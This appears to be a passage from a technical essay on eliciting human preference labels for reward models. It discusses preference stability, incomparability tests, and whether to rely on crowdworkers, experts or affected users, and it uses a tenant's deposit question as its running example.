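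Xing distinguishes comparisons that are hard because the responses are close from those that are hard because the difference is hidden. A developer can test which kind a comparison is by varying how much help the labeller gets, showing her the pair first as it is and later with a note about the point of law on which the responses differ. If her choices are evenly split without the note but mostly favour one response with it, she had missed the difference. If they stay evenly split, the responses may really be close, although she may still be missing something the note left out. The note must be neutral, or the test will measure how readily she follows advice.

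### A labeller who misreads the question

Suppose the developer asks which response is more helpful, and the labeller takes "helpful" to mean comforting. She will probably make the same choice a week later, with the responses shown in either order, and under most rewordings. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that a labeller like this can score high on every consistency test.

The developer can detect the problem through item analysis, by including pairs on which the two meanings lead to different choices, such as a cold answer with the filing deadline and a sympathetic answer without it. Two labellers might agree on 90% of the ordinary pairs, where the more informative response is also the kinder one. If one picks the cold answer in 17 of 20 special pairs and the other in 4 of 20, they are probably applying different criteria. Psychologists use a formal version of this method, called differential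 item functioning, to check whether people who answer alike on the rest of a test still differ on one item. Ghafouri and colleagues also suggest factor analysis, which identifies groups of items that people answer in similar ways, and comparing those groups across populations.

These methods show that labellers respond to different features, but not why. The labeller who picks the sympathetic answer may know that the developer wants information but think that an upset tenant needs comfort more. In a cognitive interview, the researcher asks the labeller to put the question in her own words and to think aloud as she compares the responses. If she misread the question, the developer should rewrite the instructions and collect her choices again. If she understood it but disagrees with the developer about what helps, her choices are evidence about her values, and a separate reward model may suit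 her.

A few interviews can reveal a misreading but not how common it is, so it makes sense to use them to write the special pairs and then show those pairs to everyone. Interviews can also change the preference they are meant to uncover, as happened when people explained their decisions about kidney patients. The developer should therefore record the labeller's choices before asking for her reasons.

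Another sign of a genuine preference, according to Ghafouri and colleagues, is that it predicts what people do. A developer could give labellers a thorough answer and a short answer to one of their own questions and see which they use. A labeller who marks thorough answers as better but then acts only on short ones may have been judging which answer looked more impressive.

### Stated strength, "equal" and "cannot compare"

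Asking a labeller how strongly she prefers a response takes little work, because she doesn't have to see the comparison again. In the three-day retest, people repeated strong preferences more often than slight ones. But a labeller reports the strength of her preference under the same conditions as she makes the choice, so if she has missed an error in a fluent answer, she may say that it is much better. People also use the scale differently, so a developer should compare a labeller's strong preferences with her own slight ones before comparing them with someone else's.

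Separate answers for "equal" and "cannot compare", as in the four-answer model, let a labeller say she has no preference. Nielsen and Rigotti (2022), in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, tested this with 639 people recruited online. Each gamble paid one amount if a dictionary's word of the day three days later was a verb, and another if it wasn't. For each of two gambles, people made 25 comparisons: 24 with other gambles and one with the gamble itself. They could rank the first gamble higher, rank the second higher, rank them exactly the same, or say they didn't know how they ranked them. They also answered the same questions with only the first two options, in random order.

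To encourage honest answers, Nielsen and Rigotti told people that a program would learn their tastes from their answers and might later use what it learned to pick a gamble for them. The program would ignore any pair where they said they didn't know. People could therefore identify the choices not to learn from, which a reward model's developer would also like to know.

Of the 639 people, 39% said at least once that they didn't know, but they did so in only about 3% of comparisons. The participant who said it most often did so in 17 of 50 comparisons. People seem to have understood the options. When they compared a gamble with itself, 93% called the two the same and fewer than 1% said they didn't know. They also tended to call gambles the same when the payoffs were similar, and to say they didn't know when the payoffs were far apart.

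When comparisons were hard, people were much more likely to say they didn't know. Nielsen and Rigotti gave 200 other people some gambles with hidden amounts. When each gamble had a different hidden amount, 36% said they didn't know, and when the researchers wrote the payoffs as complicated formulas, about half did. Overall, 76% of this group gave that answer at least once. Chatbot responses are harder to compare than two pairs of dollar amounts, so the 3% rate is probably too low for labellers, though the experiment doesn't show by how much.

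More facts might not help people decide. In Nielsen and Rigotti's study, 43% of participants who were unsure how likely a verb was reported at least one gap in their preferences, compared with 36% of those who were sure. When new groups were told the exact probability, 37% still reported at least one gap. Most of the gaps seem to come from unsettled attitudes to risk. Similarly, a labeller may know exactly what A and B contain and still not know how much detail she would give up for brevity.

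Offering separate answers doesn't reveal every gap in people's preferences. When people had strictly preferred one gamble with all four answers available, they chose the other gamble 14% of the time when they had only two. If their errors were independent, they picked their favourite about 92% of the time each time they were asked. Nielsen and Rigotti treat these reversals as unreported gaps, and by this measure 95% of people had at least one. That figure is weak evidence of gaps, since someone who strictly ranks about 45 pairs and reverses 14% of them at random will almost certainly reverse at least one. Stronger evidence is that people reversed most often on the questions where others most often said they didn't know.

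In *Difficult Decisions*, Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025) object that the payment scheme doesn't guarantee that honesty is a person's best strategy. Some people may also want to choose at random, which they can't teach the program. In their own experiment, people bet on which of two shapes was larger. For each shape, they stated what chance of winning a lottery would have to offer for them to swap the bet for it. They could give a range, and they could also mix the two bets. Someone with exact beliefs gives two single numbers that add up to 100%, and has no reason to mix unless both are 50%. Someone who gives a range of 45% to 55% for both shapes and mixes the bets equally doesn't fit even very general theories of complete preferences. Halevy and colleagues found that many choices fitted the standard theory, but the rest often fitted no complete preference they considered. Using a different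 betting task, Cettolin and Riedl (2019) found in *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* that about half of their participants behaved as if their preferences were incomplete.

Both experiments concern uncertain beliefs, since everyone prefers to win money. For labellers, the difficulty is often in weighing one quality against another. Bouacida (2021) elicited all the options that people were willing to choose and reached a different conclusion. Indifference was widespread, and allowing for incomplete preferences explained no more of the choices than assuming complete ones.

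Letting people choose more than one option is another way to find indifference. Gerasimou (2021), in *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, let 138 people pick several items from each of 50 menus of consumer goods. Most came close to having one consistent ranking, which usually contained more than three ties. A labeller could mark both responses as acceptable, but this wouldn't show whether she finds them equally good or can't compare them, because she might accept either response in both cases.

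Labellers can also use any extra answer, such as "cannot compare", to avoid the work of choosing. In *Choice, Deferral and Consistency*, Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues (2014) dealt with this by charging people a small amount to put off a choice between real goods. A developer could make "cannot compare" take as long as choosing, for example by asking the labeller what makes the comparison hard. Her reply would also help to distinguish a lack of information from a real conflict.

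### Improving one response slightly

Philosophers have a test for incomparability that works even if the labeller doesn't know the difference between "equal" and "cannot compare". Suppose she ranks neither A nor B higher. The developer improves A slightly, perhaps by adding the filing deadline, and calls the new response A+. If A and B were equally good, A+ should be better than B, but if they were incomparable, A+ and B may be incomparable too.

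In *Hard cases of comparison*, Messerli and Reuter (2016) asked people recruited online to imagine choosing between two careers. Some chose between being a lawyer and being an artist, and others chose between careers at two law firms. The researchers then added two holidays to one of the law careers.

| | Lawyer or artist | Two law firms |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked neither career higher at first | 42 | 92 |
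| Still ranked neither higher after the improvement | 33 (78.6%) | 9 (9.8%) |

Most people therefore treated the two firms as equal but not the two careers. In a second experiment, some people ranked neither going out with friends nor doing sports above the other, and 60% of them still ranked neither higher after a small improvement.

The test also works only if the person thinks the improved option is better. Of the 33 people who still couldn't rank the careers, only 20 said a law career with two extra holidays was better than one without them. The other 13 may not have cared about the holidays, or may have given the same answer three times without thinking. So 20 of the original 42 people (48%) gave all three answers the test requires.

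Even those three answers have other explanations. Duffy and Smith (2024), in *The random thickness of indifference*, discuss "thick" indifference, in which a small change in value leaves a person indifferent. She might notice a difference of two holidays when everything else is the same but not when she compares two whole careers. Gustafsson (2013) argues that the test fails because some of its comparisons may be indeterminate, meaning there is no definite answer to whether one option is better. A developer can't rule out these explanations with one small improvement.

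Testing a series of larger improvements gives more information. In the tenant example, A scores 2.2 for hurried use and 0.8 for unhurried use, and B scores the reverse. A ranks above B in both situations only after its unhurried score has risen by more than 1.4. The size of the improvement needed therefore measures the conflict. When Messerli and Reuter asked people how many extra holidays would make them choose one of two careers, the average was about nine. They think this shows that the careers were roughly comparable all along, partly because people who valued holidays more didn't ask for fewer. But only 71 people answered, so the researchers could easily have missed a modest relationship between how much people valued holidays and how many they asked for.

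Labellers who make random errors need to see the same comparison repeatedly. Suppose a labeller splits evenly between A and B, and picks A+, an improved version of A, over A 90% of the time. If A and B are equal, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that she will also pick A+ over B 90% of the time. The chance that she picks A+ 14 times or fewer in 20 showings is then only 1%. If she instead splits evenly between A+ and B, the chance is 98%. Before concluding that A and B are incomparable, the developer should check that she has noticed the improvement. An added deadline is obvious when A+ is shown beside the otherwise identical A, but she could overlook it when A+ is shown beside B.

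### What response time adds

A label records which response won but not how hard the choice was. Xing's reanalysis of 31,854 choices between tilted bars measures how much information response time can add. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A single choice carried 0.33 bits about which bar was closer to the target angle, but only 0.0001 bits about how much closer it was. The response time carried 0.035 bits about how much closer it was. On average, people took 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest.

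A slow choice is therefore some evidence of a small difference, but 0.035 bits is very little, so a developer would have to combine many choices to learn much. Xing also studied where people looked. For a given difference, each extra second spent looking at one bar went with an increase of 0.91 in the log odds of choosing it. Looking at a bar may have made people favour it, or they may have looked longer at the bar they already favoured.

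Response time is harder to interpret when labellers judge text. People can see two bars at a glance, but at 240 words a minute, an extra 50 words takes over 12 seconds to read, far more than the 0.8 seconds between the easiest and hardest angles. Labellers also take breaks and skim. Response time also reflects only the differences a labeller notices, and these are easier to miss in text than in tilted bars. If she doesn't notice that B misstates the law, she may choose as quickly as if the law didn't matter.

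In Nielsen and Rigotti's experiment, people took 8.8 seconds on average to give a strict preference and 10.5 seconds to say they didn't know, but the difference could have been due to chance. When they had to choose, they took about as long over pairs they had been unable to rank as over the others. After allowing for the length of the text and the labeller's usual speed, a developer can use unusually slow choices to decide which pairs to test again, but shouldn't use them to classify a pair.

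### Classifying a pair

To classify a pair, the developer first needs a standard for a clear majority within one context. A labeller who chose at random would meet each of the standards in this table about 3% to 4% of the time:

| Choices in the context | Majority needed | Chance of meeting it if she picks her favourite 80% of the time | If she picks it 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 6 | 26% | 53% |
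| 12 | 10 | 56% | 89% |
| 20 | 15 | 80% | 99% |

With 12 choices in each of two contexts, the procedure could be:

1. Treat every pair as **untested** at first. It stays untested until the labeller has explained the question in her own words and answered the special pairs as the developer intended.
2. Show the pair up to 12 times in the first context, spread over several days, with each response first half the time. If both responses have won three times, neither can reach ten, so stop and call the pair **unsettled**.
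3. If one response wins ten times, do the same in the second context.
4. If the same response wins ten times there too, the pair is **stable** across these two contexts. If the other response does, it is **context-bound**. If neither does, the pair is unsettled, although the developer can keep the ranking for the first context.
5. If the difference matters, use the small-improvement test to find out whether the labeller regards an unsettled pair as equal or incomparable.

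Testing a pair takes 20 to 24 choices if the rater's preference is stable or depends on context. If she chooses at random, the pair needs only about eight on average, because the developer can stop early. The small-improvement test adds 40 choices, 20 between A+ and A and 20 between A+ and B. Without it, testing 150 pairs takes at most 3,600 choices, or 60 hours at a minute each. Each further context adds up to 12 choices per pair.

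No developer could test every pair in a dataset this way. To limit the cost, Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating only a small set of items, though they say it is still unknown how much testing is worthwhile or whether filtering labels this way improves reward models. A small sample can show which kinds of pairs tend to be unsettled, but the developer should record the remaining pairs as untested, because results may differ even between similar pairs.

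The procedure rarely classifies a pair as stable when the labeller chooses at random, but it often misses weak preferences. If she picks her favourite 90% of the time in both contexts, it classifies the pair as stable 79% of the time. If she picks her favourite 80% of the time, that rate falls to 31%, though it is 65% with 20 choices per context. The unsettled pairs therefore include some where she has a weak preference and some where she has none. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that when someone picks A in 75% of contexts, it can be defensible to train on this as a weak preference.

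Clear preferences allow stronger guarantees about a trained system. *Learning Guarantee of Reward Modeling Using Deep Neural Networks* (Luo, Ge and colleagues, 2025) sets an upper limit on how much worse a system can do by following learned scores instead of the true ones. Without assumptions about how clear the preferences are, the limit grows with the cube root of the scores' squared error. As preferences become clearer, it approaches the squared error. If that error is 0.001, the limit falls from 0.1 to 0.001, ignoring constants. But the result depends on how clearly people prefer the best response. Deleting unsettled pairs from the dataset removes evidence that those preferences are unclear without making them clearer.

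In the tenant example, the labeller made 20 choices per context, so the standard is 15. The preference between A and B is context-bound, with majorities of 16 to 4 in opposite directions. Both pairs that include the evasive response C are unsettled, because each has a majority of only 14 to 6 in one context. Repeating the test with a larger number of choices, fixed in advance, is safer than adding choices until each majority is large enough, because stopping at that point would make chance majorities more common.

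## Whose choices to learn from: crowdworkers, experts or the people affected

A developer can test anyone's choices for stability, but she still has to decide whose choices the reward model should learn from. Many labellers are crowdworkers, who label for pay through a platform and normally won't use the system or be affected by it. She could instead ask experts, such as housing lawyers for the question about the deposit, or stakeholders, the people who will use the system or be affected by it. These groups can be answering different questions when they compare the same two responses.

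### Three questions a label can answer

Labellers can choose the response they would like to receive themselves. Participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* did this, and their instructions did not suggest that a more personal answer was better.

A pairwise label can also record a guess about someone else's preference. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), labellers decided which of two systems the user would find more satisfying. *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?* (Dong, Hu and Collier, 2024) calls this third-person evaluation. In first-person evaluation, the person the answer is meant for does the judging.

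A label can also record which response better meets a written standard. In *The Viability of Crowdsourcing for RAG Evaluation*, Gienapp, Hagen and colleagues (2025) asked crowdworkers several questions about each pair of responses, such as which was easier to follow and which looked at more aspects of the topic. They left out clarity because it depends on what the user needs to know, which their topics didn't specify.

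Suppose a crowdworker who owns her home compares the short answer A with the thorough answer B. She might pick A for herself because she likes short answers, but B for a tenant, who would need the steps. If she is told only to choose the better response, she may choose for herself on Monday and for a tenant on Friday. Her choices would then look inconsistent even if both of her opinions were stable.

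The question labellers are asked also determines how a developer can find mistakes. If a labeller guesses what a tenant would prefer, the developer can check the guess by asking the tenant, but if the labeller reports her own taste, the developer has nobody else to ask.

Written standards don't always produce agreement. Researchers often measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which allows for chance:

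$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Suppose two people each mark 20 of 100 posts as joyful. They would agree on 68% of posts by chance (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8). If they agree on 82%, kappa is 0.14/0.32, or 0.44.

In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rated replies meant to give emotional support. Their agreement, measured with a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses, was 0.80 on how much a reply soothed, 0.69 on how much it reframed, and only 0.40 on how much it endorsed. The last figure is very uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.04 to 0.64.

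### Experts and crowdworkers on the same pairs

In 2024, Miranda and colleagues published MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons between responses from six language models. Two crowdworkers and two screened experts labelled each comparison. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026), a preprint by one independent researcher, quotes Miranda and colleagues as assuming that annotators within a group don't vary, and then tests this assumption. The two experts disagreed on 50.1% of comparisons.

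Two experts who disagree have no majority label, so Jha looked at the 2,885 comparisons on which the experts agreed with each other and the crowdworkers agreed with each other. The two groups gave different labels on 23.6% of these, counting a tie as a label, and named opposite winners on 9.2%. Jha treats 9.2% as a minimum, because people within a group are more likely to agree on easy comparisons. In a second dataset, MT-Bench, the benchmark's authors and recruited experts gave different labels on 30.5% of 246 such comparisons and named opposite winners on 8.5%.

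But the groups could disagree this often even if they had the same preferences. Suppose that on each comparison, every labeller, expert or not, independently picks the better response with probability 2/3, the worse response with probability 1/6 and a tie with probability 1/6. Two labellers would then agree half the time (4/9 + 1/36 + 1/36), about as often as the real experts did. Both groups would be unanimous on 25% of comparisons, close to the real 27.6%. On those comparisons, the two groups would give different labels 20% of the time, including 10% where they pick opposite winners.

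Real comparisons vary in difficulty, so this is only a rough baseline. Regrouping the labels so that each side has one expert and one crowdworker would give a better one. If these mixed pairs disagreed with each other as often as the original groups did, expertise would explain none of the disagreement. Jha doesn't report this comparison.

Crowdworkers and experts probably favour somewhat different models, but the difference is much smaller than the 23.6% figure suggests. Replacing the experts' labels with the crowdworkers' changed the six models' win rates by −2.1 to +2.8 percentage points. Each model took part in about 3,500 comparisons, so chance alone would typically produce shifts of about one point.

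### Why the ranking of models stayed the same

Both groups' labels put the six models in the same order, because most of the reversals cancelled out. For example, if a model takes part in 1,000 comparisons, and changing the labellers turns 50 losses into wins and 42 wins into losses, 9.2% of its results reverse but its win rate rises by only 0.8 percentage points.

The spacing of the models also helped, with gaps of 11.1, 2.9, 2.8, 0.8 and 2.5 points between neighbours. Jha estimates that the closest two had a 38% chance of swapping places, and at least one model moved in 28% of the simulated repetitions. With ten models spread evenly over the same range, the chance of at least one moving would be 86%.

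Crowdworkers and experts can rank chatbots the same way but produce different reward models, because a reward model learns from each comparison separately. Suppose two chatbots answer 100 questions. On 50 of them, the first chatbot writes a short answer and the second a thorough one, and on the other 50 they swap styles. Crowdworkers pick the short answer 80% of the time, and experts pick the thorough one 80% of the time. Each chatbot wins 50 times with both groups. But a reward model trained on the crowdworkers' choices scores short answers 1.39 higher than thorough ones, and one trained on the experts' choices does the reverse, so the two would train a chatbot toward opposite styles.

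Random reversals would largely average out in a reward model too, so the danger comes from reversals that correlate with a feature of the responses. Jha conjectures that reward models inherit the disagreement between groups but doesn't train one to test this.

Research on search engines has had similar results. In *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections*, Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2025) had academics rejudge which texts were relevant to the queries in a widely used test from 2019. The new judges often disagreed with the original ones, but about 95% of pairs of search systems stayed in the same order (a Kendall correlation of 0.897). Some systems, often ones built on closed-source language models or trained to imitate them, did much worse under the new judgements. Parry and colleagues suspect that years of development against one set of judgements had fitted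 systems to the opinions of the original judges. Training a chatbot against a reward model deliberately fits it to the opinions of the people whose preferences the reward model learned from.

### Guessing what someone else wants

When labellers guess which response a user would prefer, they often disagree. In *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue*, two labellers gave the same verdict on 47.4% of 175 pairs of conversations, with a kappa of 0.19. Leaving out ties raised agreement to 65.1% and kappa to 0.30.

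When labellers disagree about what someone prefers, a researcher needs that person's own answer to tell which labeller was wrong. Dong and colleagues used opinion surveys in which people had also described themselves. They showed crowdworkers each description and asked which of two answers the person had chosen. The majority of three crowdworkers was right in 190 of 300 cases (63.3%), compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

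More votes would help only if the crowdworkers' errors were independent, which is unlikely when everyone reads the same description. Dong and colleagues point out that knowing someone is a doctor tells us little about what she likes to drink. If most doctors prefer coffee, the crowdworkers may all guess that she does too, and they will all be wrong if she prefers tea. GPT-4 was right in 187 of the same 300 cases, which suggests that the descriptions, not the judges, limited accuracy.

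Judging answers on a user's behalf may get harder as the user's wishes get more specific. In *From Feelings to Metrics*, Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues (2026) asked six graduate students which of two coding answers would better suit either a novice or an advanced developer. Pairs of students agreed 94.4% of the time on ordinary benchmark prompts, with a kappa of 0.80. When the prompts were rewritten to include the user's particular requirements, they agreed 40.0% of the time, with a kappa of −0.17, which is worse than chance. Some students said they skimmed the longer answers, relied on rules of thumb and struggled to judge technical preferences they didn't share.

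Very few of the comparisons used personalised prompts, and Itzhak and colleagues call the result for those prompts inconclusive. The three language models acting as judges agreed on every personalised comparison, but the researchers had chosen comparisons on which the models tended to agree. No real novice or developer said which answer suited them, so even perfect agreement wouldn't show that the models were right.

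Reading someone's feelings from a text is also difficult. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) collected 729 social media posts from 123 people, who marked which of 27 emotions, if any, each of their posts expressed. Six outsiders then judged each post. Agreement between the author's labels and the outsiders' majority, measured by kappa, ranged from 0 to 0.45 depending on the emotion. Outsiders who shared the author's age group, gender and race did slightly better than those who differed on at least two of these. Choosing between chatbot responses is a different task, but a labeller deciding whether a tenant wants comfort or a filing deadline must first judge how upset the tenant is.

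A reward model trained on outsiders' guesses will learn what outsiders expect users to like. Zhang, Liu and August (2026), in *Re-Centering Humans in LLM Personalization*, built personalised responses from the past conversations of 50 real users. In 54.6% of cases, outside judges found the personalised response no better than a generic one. The predictions of reward models trained on such ratings correlated only modestly with them. The personalisation may have been poor, since language models often inferred too much from a conversation, for example concluding from one translation request that the user was learning French. But the judges may also have missed improvements that the users would have noticed. The users themselves, whom the researchers knew only by scrambled internet addresses, did not rate the responses.

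### When the person concerned is the judge

The clearest comparison of the two kinds of judge comes from web search. Chouldechova and Mease (2013), in *Differences in Search Engine Evaluations Between Query Owners and Non-Owners*, collected 23,530 queries that paid assessors had made on Google for their own reasons. Without being told which queries were hers, each assessor then compared two sets of ten results for her own query and for other people's queries, and picked the set she would prefer if she had made the search.

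In five experiments, the researchers made one of the two sets of results worse on average, for example by moving lower-ranked results up the list. In all five, owners favoured the better set more strongly than other assessors did. This held even in an experiment designed to guard against owners simply recognising results they had seen before. It kept the top result in both sets but filled the rest from further down the list, using results 12 to 20 in one set and 42 to 50 in the other.

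The same people acted as owners for some queries and as outsiders for others, so differences in skill or care between two groups of people can't easily explain the result. Owners presumably did better because they knew why they had searched. But Google's own ranking determined which set counted as "better", so the experiments don't show that owners are right when they disagree with that ranking.

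A sixth experiment tested a real change to the search algorithm. Outsiders disliked the change, while owners were roughly neutral. Actual users' behaviour had also been much closer to neutral than assessors' earlier ratings. Chouldechova and Mease admit that one case is not convincing evidence, but a chatbot developer would want this kind of check because it compares labels with what people do.

*Relevance assessment* (Bailey, Craswell and colleagues, 2008) compared three groups of judges: task experts who had written the search topic, experts who hadn't written it, and people who were neither. Agreement was low. Bailey and colleagues conclude that outsiders may be able to replace the other judges, provided comparisons between systems are treated with some caution, but they prefer the topic writers. According to Chouldechova and Mease, the topic writers agreed more with the other experts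 than with the outsiders, which suggests that expertise can replace some of what the person concerned knows.

### What a change of choice may mean in each group

Suppose a crowdworker and a tenant each compare A and B 40 times, and each choose A half the time. The crowdworker may imagine a different tenant each time, sometimes one with a simple case and sometimes one whose landlord will fight, so a description of the tenant could settle her choice. The tenant already knows her own case, but she may be torn between finishing quickly and making sure she doesn't miss an exception that would cost her the deposit. More facts might not help her choose between them.

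If so, the developer should respond to the crowdworker's 20–20 record by giving her more information and asking again, but may have to respond to the tenant's identical record by leaving the pair unranked. The crowdworker also has nothing to lose by answering carelessly, so more of her changes may be label noise.

This is a hypothesis. Jha's data contain one label per person for each comparison, and the participants in the three-day retest judged only answers to their own questions, so neither study compares how stable the two groups are. The opposite could also be true. A worried tenant might choose differently as her mood changes, while a crowdworker who always picks the longer response would make the same choice almost every time. A developer who gave more weight to consistent labellers, as some of the reliability methods do, would then favour the person who had thought less about the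 question.

### Choosing the labellers

A person with a stake in the answer has a reason to read carefully and knows her own needs, but she may not know the law. The tenant with £1,000 at stake still underestimated her chance of recovering the deposit without a lawyer, and an expert could have corrected her. Chouldechova and Mease describe a study by Kinney and colleagues in which general assessors judged programming and biomedical searches partly by how prominently the query's keywords appeared, while experts gave better and more detailed judgements. But a housing lawyer has no special knowledge of how much a tenant is willing to read.

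It therefore makes sense to ask each group a different question. Lawyers can say whether a response misstates the law, tenants can say whether it is worth the time it takes to read, and crowdworkers can judge which of two correct responses is easier to follow. The developer would still have to combine these answers, which may favor different responses.

Crowdworkers are much cheaper than experts. Gienapp and colleagues collected 47,320 judgements at about $0.06 each, or $0.30 for a label based on five people's judgements. Each judgement took about 0.6 minutes. A lawyer who charged $200 an hour would cost $2 per judgement at that speed, and more if she checked the law, which would take much longer. When Gienapp and colleagues compared a sample of the crowdworkers' judgements with experts', they found no sign that the crowdworkers were systematically failing at the task. The people affected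 may not charge more than crowdworkers, but they are harder to find, and each can speak from experience about only a few questions.

The stakeholders who take part may also differ from those who don't. Chouldechova and Mease sensibly asked people not to submit very personal queries, so we learn least from their study about the searches people most want to keep private. Depending on the experiment, the researchers could use only 39% to 55% of the queries, mostly because assessors didn't complete their tasks. Li and colleagues wanted equal numbers from every combination of age, gender and race, but found too few people in some groups on their recruitment platform. A developer would probably find it even harder to recruit tenants facing eviction.

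Self-interest can bias the choices of both experts and the people affected. A lawyer may favour response C because it sends tenants to lawyers. A tenant may favour a response that exaggerates what her landlord owes her. The answer also affects landlords, who might prefer the response that leaves out how to make a claim. All of them may choose consistently, so testing their choices for stability wouldn't reveal the bias. The developer has to decide whose interests the system should serve before she collects any labels, and then report which groups she asked. A crowdworker has no stake in the outcome, which is an advantage on questions of fact.

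### Comparing the stability of both groups

A study could adapt Chouldechova and Mease's design to test whether stakeholders and outsiders change their choices for different reasons. It would recruit tenants who have each asked a chatbot about their own deposit. Each tenant would compare responses to their own question and to other tenants' questions, making them a stakeholder for some pairs and an outsider for others. Crowdworkers who have never rented would judge the same pairs. If the crowdworkers' choices were less stable than those of tenants judging other tenants' cases, their lack of renting experience would be a likely reason.

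Everyone would need to answer the same question, such as which response they would prefer if they had asked. If outsiders instead guessed what the tenant would prefer, researchers couldn't tell whether their answers differed from the tenant's because they had no stake or because they guessed wrong. A separate, randomly chosen group of outsiders could make that guess, and the researchers could compare their answers with the tenant's own.

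Participants would then repeat the pairs after a delay, in a new order. Tenants may remember their choices about their own cases better, which would make their preferences look more stable than they are. Some may also have got their money back in the meantime. The researchers should ask tenants about both.

Suppose the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 68% and 78% test-retest agreement at the usual 5% significance level. If all answers were independent, they would need about 305 repeated comparisons from each of two separate groups. They need more because answers from the same person tend to resemble each other. If each person repeats 30 pairs and the correlation between that person's answers is 0.05, the researchers need 1 + 29 × 0.05, or 2.45, times as many. That is about 750 comparisons per group, which would take 25 people.

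A difference in agreement wouldn't explain why people changed their choices. The researchers could add a short, accurate description of the tenant's case to a random half of the repeated pairs, and show those pairs several times. If the hypothesis is right, the description should make outsiders more consistent but have little effect on the tenant, who already knew the facts. She should also say "cannot compare" more often than the outsiders once everyone has the same facts. If the description made her more consistent too, she had probably overlooked something about her own case, and her earlier changes of choice would be poor evidence that she was torn.

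## What to do with a pair the reward model leaves unranked

When labellers' choices leave two responses to a tenant's question, A and B, unranked, a chatbot still has to send A, B or something else. Whichever it sends more often appears to be the one it ranks higher. If so, leaving pairs unranked in the reward model achieves nothing, because the chatbot's behaviour will rank them anyway.

Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, replies that having to choose something doesn't imply a ranking. Someone offered either a Fabergé egg or her long-lost wedding album may pick one arbitrarily, even if the small-improvement test shows that she can't compare them. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, defends complete preferences but uses nearly the same test to tell gaps from ties. He points out that if gaps and ties didn't differ in some such way, replacing every tie in a complete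 ranking with a gap would change nothing in practice.

So a chatbot can send B without anyone having claimed that B is better. The developer therefore shouldn't report that people prefer B, or train the chatbot to send it more often.

The objection is still partly right, because a chatbot's response probabilities can't reflect every missing ranking. Suppose A+ is better than A in both contexts, but neither is ranked against B. The odds of sending A+ rather than B equal the odds of A+ over A multiplied by the odds of A over B. If training doubles the odds of A+ over A and keeps the odds of A over B the same, it also doubles the odds of A+ over B, even though it was supposed to leave those odds unchanged. The developer therefore needs a rule for choosing responses as well as a ranking.

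### The options and what they cost

The scores from the tenant example show how much reward we would lose under each rule. Let's add a response D, a medium-length answer that scores 1.4 in both contexts, and suppose that half of tenants are in a hurry.

| What the chatbot sends | Hurried | Unhurried | Average | Worse context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (short) | 2.2 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| B (thorough) | 0.8 | 2.2 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
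| D (medium) | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| A and B equally often | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| B three times as often as A | 1.15 | 1.85 | 1.5 | 1.15 |

The least demanding rule is to send any response that no other response beats in both contexts. This rules out the evasive C but allows A, B and D. The rule never contradicts a ranking that the contexts share, but it doesn't help choose among those three. With many contexts, it would rule out very little.

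Another option is to keep whatever the chatbot did before training. If the starting model wrote three thorough answers for every short one, hurried tenants would average 1.15 and unhurried tenants 1.85. The developer avoids choosing between short and thorough answers, but the chatbot would still write mostly thorough ones because of the text the starting model learned from, not because of what tenants want.

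Sending A and B equally often gives an average score of 1.5 across the tenants in each context, compared with the 1.4 that D gives every tenant. But half the hurried tenants would get the long answer and half the unhurried ones the short answer, and each of these mismatches scores only 0.8. The mixture is better than D only if a gain of 0.8 for one tenant outweighs a loss of 0.6 for another.

The chatbot could also ask whether the tenant is in a hurry, then send the response that scores 2.2. This raises the average score by 0.7, before subtracting a penalty for the interruption. If tenants answer correctly only 75% of the time, the average falls to 1.85 and the gain halves to 0.35. A system that relied on a single score per response would calculate no gain from asking, because A and B would be tied.

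Benavoli and colleagues prove a more general result about a system that can act, do nothing or defer to a person. If the person is fully rational, the system always has reason to leave her in control. If she sometimes makes mistakes, the system must represent its uncertainty about what she wants, or it may act without her.

The chatbot's choice of question matters. A tenant can answer "How much time do you have?" even if she has never thought about how long an answer should be, but "Which of these is better?" may get an arbitrary reply if she can't compare them.

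### Leaving the choice to the user

Offering both responses avoids the need to ask, but gives the tenant more to read. The chatbot could put the two-sentence answer first and the steps below it, so that a hurried tenant can stop early. The combined text is a new response, which labellers could compare with A, B and D. Some gaps in the ranking may matter less once someone writes a response that does well in both contexts.

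*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives a general argument for postponing such choices. It compares two ways of training a system to predict whether something is true. The first builds the user's priorities into training, for example by penalising missed cases more heavily than false alarms. The second trains the system to report accurate probabilities and lets the user apply her priorities afterwards.

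With the first method, training may merge cases that a later user would want to separate. Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 30% in some cases and 70% in others. If the trained system outputs about 50% for both, no later rule can separate them. Gans proves that training without the user's priorities is at least as good for every later decision if building them in makes extra information less valuable during training. He notes that this condition can fail for common ways of weighting errors.

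The same applies to context scores. A developer who stores (2.2, 0.8) for A and (0.8, 2.2) for B can average them later, with weights that fit how people use the system, but can't recover the two scores from a stored average. Gans also finds that RLHF helps when the objective is stable and matches what people want. When objectives vary or may change, training toward one fixed combination of them makes the system less adaptable.

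His argument assumes that the person making the final choice can do it well. He finds that building the priorities in can be better when using detailed information takes too much effort. A tenant choosing between A and B has this problem. She knows how much time she has, but she can't tell whether an exception in B applies to her until she reads it. If missing it could cost her the deposit, the developer has a reason to put that exception in every version.

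### Scores that allow for the worse context

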